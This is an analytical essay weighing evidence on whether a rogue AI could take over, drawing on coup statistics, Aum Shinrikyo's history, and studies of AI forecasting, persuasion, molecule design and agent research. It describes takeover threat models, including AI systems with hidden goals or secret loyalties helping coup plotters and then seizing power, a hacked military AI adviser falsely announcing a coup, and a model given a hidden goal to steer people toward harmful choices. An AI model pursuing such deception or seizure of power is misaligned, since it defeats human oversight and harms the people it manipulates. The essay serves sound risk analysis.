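Skeptics prefer to compare people with other people. Lee argues in Understanding AI that rulers can control people cleverer than themselves. Allied leaders, he says, had no trouble keeping control of the war effort while scientists built the atomic bomb and broke German codes. He sees the same pattern in the modern United States, where he thinks wealth and fame helped Donald Trump win power at least as much as raw intelligence did.

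Some of the scientists did try to influence how governments used their work. In 1939 Leo Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into nuclear weapons. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender, but the petition never reached him. This supports Lee, since Szilard influenced the government when he proposed a weapon but not when he urged restraint.

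The case of Klaus Fuchs supports the other side. Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, and British investigators did not get a confession until 1950. He gained no power himself, but he used a position of trust to help change the balance of power between two countries, and for years nobody noticed. An AI that people trusted with important work might have similar opportunities.

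Like the Swedish test scores, these careers can't show what a mind far beyond the human range could do.

### How a few people seize a country

Unlike the other cases, coups provide a large number of attempts that researchers have counted. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded.

So an attempt to overthrow a government has a reasonable chance of success, but Powell and Thyne count only attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite. Niger's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded the presidential guard when he seized power in 2023. Even insiders often fail. On August 29, 2026, soldiers fought Tchiani's forces in the capital for several hours without removing him, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*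 (2026).

In episode 46 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a minority of an army can carry out a coup. Most soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they try to be on the winning side. If each officer expects the rest to accept the new rulers, accepting them is the safest choice, even if most officers preferred the old government. The plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they call the senior generals together, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough.

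Coup plotters don't have to defeat the whole army if they can stop most of it from acting. This is a serious problem for the argument that a rogue AI would lose because it started with less force than everyone else combined. But plotters have rank and colleagues who are used to obeying them, and an escaped AI would have neither.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, examines how AI could help a small group seize power. It identifies leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, so they too would start as insiders. A ruler today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part in a coup, but AI systems could replace them and obey one person. A company's leader could also build a secret loyalty into its AI that passed from each generation to the next, or keep the best systems for planning and hacking away from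 everyone else. In one of the report's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, and the adviser tells everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded.

A coup of this kind is not an AI takeover, because people would be in charge, but it could become one. Forethought warns that AI systems with hidden goals might help the plotters and then seize power from them. The plotters would struggle to resist because they would have replaced their human supporters with AI. An AI could therefore get inside access from people who already had it. For this reason, Forethought wants militaries to buy AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding too much of it.

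Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but Davidson thinks these countries are less well protected against leaders who remove the limits on their own power one at a time. He gives Venezuela as an example. Powell and Thyne leave such cases out, so the coup success rate they report doesn't cover this slower route.

### What the success rate leaves out

The figure of about 50 percent also depends on what researchers count. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival dataset, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026.

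| What counts as an attempt | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Open attempts, 1950–2010 (Powell and Thyne) | 50% |
| Open attempts, 1945–2026 (Cline Center) | 54% |
| Open attempts and known conspiracies, 1945–2026 (Cline Center) | 41% |

Even the lowest figure leaves out plots that were abandoned or never discovered. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that plotters rarely act without some assurance of success, because failure can mean prison or death. It counts 491 attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That is about one attempt for every 25 country-years and one success for every 50.

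An AI that waited for a good opportunity would also succeed more often than one that attacked at random, so the success rate could be high even if there were very few attempts. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, but an AI takeover would have to meet a far higher standard.

### A cult that kept trying

In the discussion on Understanding AI, Lee replies to Karnofsky that anyone who built a private army would be caught, because large factories need permits and workers would get suspicious. Even a remote island would need ports before anybody could build there. Forethought agrees that such a project is slow and visible today, but expects AI to make it faster and to replace the workers who might report it. The history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, suggests that people can miss dangerous preparations even when humans do all the work.

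Aum tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the difficulties the cult had with both, despite having money and trained scientists. *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* (Bleek) concludes that repeated failures did not deter the cult, and that it grew bolder because its earlier actions had no consequences. American agencies did no better than the Japanese police. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1995) found that none of them had considered the cult dangerous, although it operated fairly openly in several countries.

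In June 1994 Aum released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. The police at first suspected a local resident. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a book by the former police official Takashi Kakimi, describes what happened next:

- **August 1994:** Police learn that an Aum affiliate has bought chemicals that could be used to make sarin.
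- **November 16, 1994:** A police laboratory finds traces of sarin in soil from near an Aum site.
- **March 20, 1995:** Aum releases sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000.
- **March 22, 1995:** Police carry out the raid they had planned for that day.

The police had strong evidence four months before the subway attack. They delayed a raid because it would endanger officers, the Tokyo force had no jurisdiction over the known crimes, and they needed equipment from the military. "We were completely behind," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). Six members of the Tokyo police belonged to the cult and may have warned it about the raid.

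The Aum case weakens the skeptics' assumption that people would notice failed experiments and stop them. Aum's early failures attracted little attention, and the police acted too late even after they found clear evidence. But the case also supports the skeptics. Aum was rich and determined, yet after years of effort its weapons still fell far short of its ambitions, so experiments did not quickly make up for a lack of knowledge. And although a group may go unpunished for years while it prepares, it is much less likely to survive an open attack. The police arrested Aum's leader within two months of its attack on the capital.

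### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Precedents can show that something is possible, but not how likely an AI would be to succeed. Cortés's conquest shows that a few hundred invaders can bring down an empire if they find enough allies, and Aum's attacks show that a group can make chemical weapons without being stopped in time. Estimating an AI's chance of success would require a count of comparable attempts, including the failures, and no AI with a real chance of winning has made such an attempt.

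People can get almost any estimate of an AI's chance of taking over the world by choosing what to compare it with. Nobody has conquered the world, so a skeptic who counts attempts at world conquest finds a success rate of zero. A risk proponent who counts first meetings between humans and large animals finds that the animals usually lost. About half of coup attempts have succeeded. Each comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether an AI would be more like a would-be world conqueror, a new species or a coup plotter.

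Even a close precedent can lead to wrong predictions. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). More than 30 years after the attack, no terrorist group has done so on the scale they feared.

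## Controlled tests of forecasting, persuasion and laboratory work

No past conquest or coup involved a rogue AI, but researchers can test AI systems on some of the skills a takeover would require. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. titotal argued that developing new biological machines would take a lot of trial and error. By December 2026, experiments had produced evidence on all three subjects, though none had tested exactly what the skeptics claimed.

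### How ForecastBench measures accuracy

ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the people who have done best in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks the institute asks AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that half the questions, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent, come from public data. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The systems can't have learned the answers in training because the events haven't happened yet.

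The institute grades the answers with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p, the score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose that q is the best probability anyone could give an event. A forecaster who says p will then score, on average,

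q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term measures the forecaster's own error and is zero when p equals q. The first term is luck, the irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and even a perfect forecaster can't avoid it. Nobody knows q, so nobody can tell how much of a score is luck. A perfect forecaster would score about 0.08 on questions where q was always 9 percent, and a mediocre one could get the same score on more predictable questions.

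### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, scored 0.131. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The comparison was indirect because the superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed. The two had answered no questions in common, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty.

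GPT-4.5 also took a shortcut on the market questions, mostly repeating the current market price that the institute gave it with each one. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of the 122 matched them exactly.

Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater built a system in which several AI agents search the news separately and another agent looks into their disagreements (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). The system scored 0.1076 on the questions from July 2024, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters, which is a statistical tie. It did worse on 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets, where it scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. But an average of the AI's forecasts and the price beat the price alone, so the AI's forecasts contained information that the price did not. These tests used past events, and the team estimated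 that about 1.65 percent of the search results revealed later information.

In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably caught up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system came from a company called Cassi AI, and it was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute tested whether each leading system differed from the superforecasters in accuracy:

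| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two systems) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large by luck if the two sides are equally accurate. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before concluding that a difference is real, and these are all well above that. But failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, because a test with too few questions can miss a real one. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

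### An old human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected a week later in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters had made their predictions once, two years earlier, and had worked largely alone. They normally discuss questions and update their answers, and in controlled trials teams of forecasters have consistently beaten individuals. The AI had therefore matched old predictions made without the superforecasters' usual methods. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

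The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by matching AI against current professionals on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the best bots did against a team of professionals in each season. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
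| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the best forecasters may have kept a small lead. These results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's because the human baseline was up to date.

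### The price everyone could see

The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) raises a different objection in *The Copier Line*, which compares 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 forecasters will look skilled by luck. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers these p-values worth reporting because other people had already singled out the two forecasters for attention.

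The comparison is a little harsh on the models, since it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, while their prompt gave a price from ten days earlier. It is also a weak test of the superforecasters, because only 57 of their market questions had been settled. So the analysis doesn't show that beating the market is impossible. Its more important finding is that including the price raised the score of the institute's own test models from 51.5 to 68.1, on an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50. They would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

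This matters for a takeover because an AI with a secret plan would have no market prices to consult. Traders who have never heard of the plan can't price the chance that a particular general will obey a forged order. The Bridgewater system suggests that AI can partly make up for a missing price by searching the news. When the researchers withheld prices on market questions from ForecastBench, searching improved the system's score from 0.116 to 0.085 (lower is better). But news searches wouldn't reveal much about whether the general would obey.

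### Parity and outperformance

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not outperform superforecasters still stands now that AI has drawn level, but they can no longer defend it by saying that AI forecasters are clearly worse. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander calls the prediction a great test case. If AI stops improving near the level of the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, but if it goes far beyond that level, it may do the same in other skills. Writing in July 2026, he expected a decisive answer within two years. The bots' score at Metaculus hardly changed between spring and summer, but a single season is too short to show that they have reached a limit.

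AI forecasters are already much faster than people. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that they are now close, and that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. An AI that steered toward power in small steps could get a forecast nearly as good as a superforecaster's before every step, which no human plotter would have time to do. The tests are much weaker evidence about long plans, because the scores include only questions that have already been settled, and most of those looked only a few weeks or months ahead.

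### How much a conversation changes people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of persuasion trials. In these trials, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models shifted agreement by about 9 points on average, relative to a control group that no AI had tried to persuade. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted it by almost 12.

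Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. At that rate, gaining another ten points from size alone would take about two million times as much. Training methods made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed.

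In these trials, telling the AI about the participant made it less than half a point more persuasive on average, which gives little support to the science fiction idea of an AI that persuades by finding each person's hidden weakness. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

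A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2025 trials didn't include human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held more than about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

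| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterward, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive, and the AI stayed about 4 points ahead.

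This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least on matters of opinion. But the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI might therefore have a smaller advantage in a spoken conversation, where it can't deliver 300 words in a second. The people in the trial also didn't know their persuaders, and it might be harder for an AI to outdo a friend or colleague.

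The newer models in this study had an effect of about 13 points, only slightly more than the best model in the 2025 trials. The two sets of trials used different issues, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that AI is improving as fast at persuasion as at mathematics or programming.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, in most cases about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last, and people who use a chatbot every day have many such conversations.

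### From opinions to actions

Opinion trials are a weaker test than the one Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, because people can change their minds about taxes without giving anything up. In the last part of the same study, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although their firm had collected money for this charity for years. Donating goes against a person's narrow self-interest, but participants could give up at most £1, and most people approve of the cause. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

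An AI can also get people to sign petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 people about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

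In both experiments, the correlation between a method's effect on people's opinions and its effect on their actions was close to zero. The fact-heavy approach that works best on opinions was the least effective of eight at getting signatures. The AI mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause. If this pattern holds for more serious requests, an AI seeking human help would do better to look for sympathizers than to convert opponents. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs recruit human allies, requires only that they find sympathizers.

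The closest large test of persuading people against their own interests comes from Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave the model Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people toward a riskier investment, and had it talk to participants in Britain, the United States and India. There were 10,101 participants in all, and a third of them read one-sided information cards instead. The results depended on the subject:

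| Subject | Beliefs | Actions in principle | Actions with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | AI beat the cards | AI beat the cards (signing a petition) | No significant difference (donating) |
| Finance | AI beat the cards | No significant difference (seeing an adviser) | AI beat the cards (investing a bonus) |
| Health | Mixed | No significant difference (seeing an adviser) | No significant difference (buying a supplement) |

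In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. It used them in 30 percent of its messages in the policy conversations, compared with 9 percent when it had only the hidden goal. But the extra manipulation made no significant difference to what people did in any of the three topics.

A smaller trial of 233 people, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), found a similar effect. AI agents with hidden incentives shifted people's ratings toward options that were bad for them, and giving the agents established manipulation tactics did not add to the harm. But participants only rated the options and didn't face the consequences of choosing them.

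No experiment is likely to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction directly, because researchers can't ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. Even the Google DeepMind study used invented funds and supplements, involved very small sums, and compared AI with cards rather than with trained people.

Average effects may also be the wrong measure for a takeover, because an AI might need a few people to make a large sacrifice. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would agree to a dangerous request. An AI that asked a million people would find 100 helpers. But if one person in 100 reported the request, there would also be 10,000 reports. The AI would have to be good at choosing whom to ask, and none of these trials measured that.

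### Designing molecules that work the first time

titotal's argument about experiments is easier to test, on a small scale, with binders. A binder is a molecule that attaches to a chosen target, usually a protein. Antibodies are natural binders, and many drugs work in the same way. Designers once relied on physical calculations of the kind titotal describes, and then made large numbers of candidates to find a few that worked. According to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, generally fewer than 1 percent of these designs succeeded, and for some targets fewer than 0.01 percent.

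AI tools have raised that figure greatly. *BoltzGen* describes a design tool that its developers tried on nine proteins unlike any in the existing data on how proteins bind. They made 15 or fewer designs for each protein and got strong binders for six of the nine. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, the developers of another tool, BindCraft, reported that 10 to 100 percent of their designs worked, depending on the target. In *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025), researchers used AI to redesign part of a known antibody. Of the 190 versions they made, 42 percent bound with measurable strength, and one bound about five times as tightly as the original.

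The success rate determines how many candidates a laboratory has to make. If each design works with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n designs works is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Success rate per design | Designs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 40% | 6 |

A project that once required a large screening program may now need a few dozen test tubes. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that better design can replace experiments, and the tools that made it possible are far short of superintelligence. Like AlphaFold, though, they depended on decades of laboratory measurements.

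Developers also tend to report their tools' best results. In an open contest, teams from 42 countries submitted 12,000 AI designs meant to make immune cells respond to a protein found on some cancers. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* reports that only 707, about 6 percent, clearly worked, and that teams' success rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 percent. The designs had to do more than bind, which is probably one reason the overall rate was lower. Other researchers used BindCraft to design peptides, which are much shorter than most proteins. The tool succeeded at two binding sites but produced no detectable binding at a third, according to *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*.

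Sticking to a target is also one of the simplest things a protein can do. titotal's doubts concerned a factory made of many proteins that have to work together. If such a machine had ten new parts and each design had a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten would work on the first attempt would be only about 1 in 10,000. A designer who could test each part separately would need only about six designs per part to have a good chance of finding one that works. But the parts might still fail to work together, and testing them together would again require a laboratory.

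### Learning from failed designs

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google that shows what an AI can do when its first designs fail. The researchers asked AI agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target. The targets were thrombin, which helps blood to clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscles. The agents proposed about 1,000 candidates, a laboratory tested them, and the agents used the results to plan the next round.

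| Share of new designs that worked | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26% | 42% |
| Myoglobin | 10% | 4% | 34% |

All 167 new thrombin designs failed in the first round because they stuck to other pieces of DNA that the test required. In the second round, most of the designs that bound to myoglobin also bound to other proteins. The agents worked out the reason from the data without human help and switched to different shapes. The problem largely went away in the third round.

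The researchers also checked whether software could have replaced the laboratory. They used 12 measures from existing prediction programs to try to pick out the successful myoglobin designs in the third round. Ten did about as well as guessing or worse. The other two estimated how neatly a strand would fold and did not account for the target.

Both sides can use this experiment. The skeptics are right that the AI couldn't get good results by calculation alone, and its early mistakes were of the unexpected kind that titotal predicts. But it needed only three rounds of about ten days each, and at about $3 per candidate, the roughly 4,400 candidates cost about $13,000 in total. Such an order would not look suspicious. The results were modest, though. The completely new thrombin designs that the researchers tested individually bound only weakly, and the strongest binders were improved versions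 of published ones.

### Better approximations in physics

AI has also begun to improve the approximations behind titotal's band-gap argument. LDA, the faster of the two methods titotal compares, belongs to a family of methods that use a density functional, a formula that estimates the energy of a group of electrons from how densely they are packed in each place. An exact formula exists in principle, but nobody knows it, so physicists have spent decades constructing approximations by hand.

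Researchers at Microsoft instead trained an AI model, Skala, to learn the formula (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). Skala predicted the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms with an average error of about one kilocalorie per mole. Chemists call this "chemical accuracy" because it is roughly what they need to predict the results of experiments. Skala was more accurate on this test than conventional formulas that take much longer to run.

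titotal was right to say that a better approximation might not exist, but in this case one did. Skala's training data are also important for the dispute. Unlike AlphaFold, it learned mainly from very accurate calculations, which an AI could carry out without a laboratory. Those calculations are practical only for small molecules, because doubling the size of a molecule makes them take about 128 times as long. Skala therefore has to extend what it learned from small molecules to larger ones.

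Skala doesn't settle titotal's own example, because its developers tested it on molecules and not on the band gaps of crystals, which are a well-known weakness of this family of methods.

### Novices in a laboratory

An AI without robots would have to rely on people to do its laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5 percent of those with AI completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

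The result supports the skeptics' view that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. But the percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

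The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026, and nobody has published a trial of this size with newer ones. Even a clear failure in such a trial would mainly be evidence against plans that depend on amateurs. An AI with money could hire trained technicians or send orders to a commercial laboratory, as the one in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario does. The obstacle would then be that those professionals might ask what the work was for.

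## What AI systems in use show

By the end of 2026, AI systems were proving theorems, rewriting large programs and doing much of the daily research at the companies that develop them. This work is longer and more varied than the tasks in controlled tests, but nobody sets up a fair comparison for it. AI has advanced fastest on problems whose answers a computer can check. Work that depends on physical experiments has sped up much less.

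### Answers a computer can check

Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Less than five months later, on October 6, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so people use fast methods that get close to the best answer. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard method always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. The proof implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a huge class of problems that nearly all computer scientists consider hard is easy. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture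 for years, considers the AI's construction completely new.

On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. The paper settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

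These results strongly support the risk proponents' claim that AI capabilities don't stop at the human level. But the AI's Unique Games proof supports titotal's argument that a better approximation may not exist, because it shows that many problems have none. This limit applies to the hardest cases, though, and an engineer who can choose the problem may never encounter one.

Mathematics suits AI because a program can check a proof line by line, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from the summer of 2026 on ten old problems. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost of each result at less than $2,000 but didn't reveal how many other problems it had tried. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says the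 company tried other major problems without success. If nine equally expensive attempts failed for every one that worked, each result would still have cost less than $20,000. An AI planning a takeover could also draw up ten plans with little computing time, but no program could check which of them would work.

Even in mathematics, AI makes mistakes that people have to find. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the day after releasing them because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It revised 14 others the same day. A similar error in an AI's secret plan might go unnoticed until a step failed.

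Programming shows the same pattern. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. A translation is unusually easy to check because the new program should do whatever the old one did. Someone designing a new product has no earlier program to compare it with.

Like proving theorems, breaking into computers is a problem with checkable answers. A password either works or it doesn't, and an attacker can often practice on a private copy of the target's software. So AI has probably advanced quickly in one of the skills that a rogue AI would need first, to get money and more computers to run on. This makes the pattern less reassuring for skeptics than it would be if AI had advanced quickly only in skills like proving theorems, which don't give it military power.

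### Answers that need an experiment

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

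Science can speed up even while its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory has ten new ideas a month and can test eight, so its backlog grows by two. If AI doubles the number of new ideas to 20 and helps the laboratory test ten a month, the backlog grows by ten, although the laboratory is testing 25 percent more ideas than before.

But the time saved is modest. A scientist who now does 45 hours of work in 38 is about 18 percent faster. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a shopping trip would suggest a modest gain, because AI has shortened the journey but left the hour in the store mostly unchanged.

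The survey therefore supports Lee and titotal, who argue that even clever ideas have to be tested, and that getting results takes time. It doesn't show how long the wait would be if a much more capable AI chose the experiments. Such an AI might pick the three ideas in a hundred that were worth testing, and then the backlog would hardly matter. In the laboratory trials at Google, AI agents needed only three rounds to get useful results. The survey also relies on scientists' own impressions, and nobody checked whether the extra hypotheses were any good.

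### How often agents finish a task

AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how much it relies on slow experiments. Its experiments run on computers, but some take weeks and use enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI agents do this work inside the company. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks the agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents.

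A 46 percent success rate is impressive for a single task, but an agent with that rate would usually fail at a plan with many steps. It would complete five tasks in a row only about 2 percent of the time (0.46⁵). If it could check each result and retry once after a failure, its success rate would rise to 71 percent for each task (1 − 0.54²) and about 18 percent for all five.

| Tries allowed per task | All five succeed at March's rate (23%) | All five succeed at October's rate (46%) |
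|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 42% |
| 5 | 21% | 79% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the check catches every failure. If it caught only half of them, a single retry would raise the chance of completing all five tasks to about 7 percent instead of 18. The attempts are probably not independent either. An agent that fails because it lacks some skill will probably fail again, which makes retries less useful. But if the five tasks are similar, an agent that can do one can probably do the rest, so its chance of finishing all five on the first try could be much higher than 2 percent.

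Skeptics are right that AI of this quality couldn't carry out a long plan without many corrections. But this could change quickly. In the table, the success rate on single tasks doubled in seven months, which made five successes in a row 32 times as likely. Being able to check whether a step worked matters about as much as skill, which is one reason AI does so well at mathematics. In politics or war, an AI might not learn for months that a step had failed, and it might not get a second try.

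Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A plan that needed one task of each kind would work only about 20 percent of the time. The agents did poorly on the coding tasks even though a computer can test code, so the difference between checkable and physical work doesn't explain every weakness.

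People also give these agents a lot of help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas the researchers discussed, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI working against its developers would have to manage without their corrections, or get them without revealing what it was doing.

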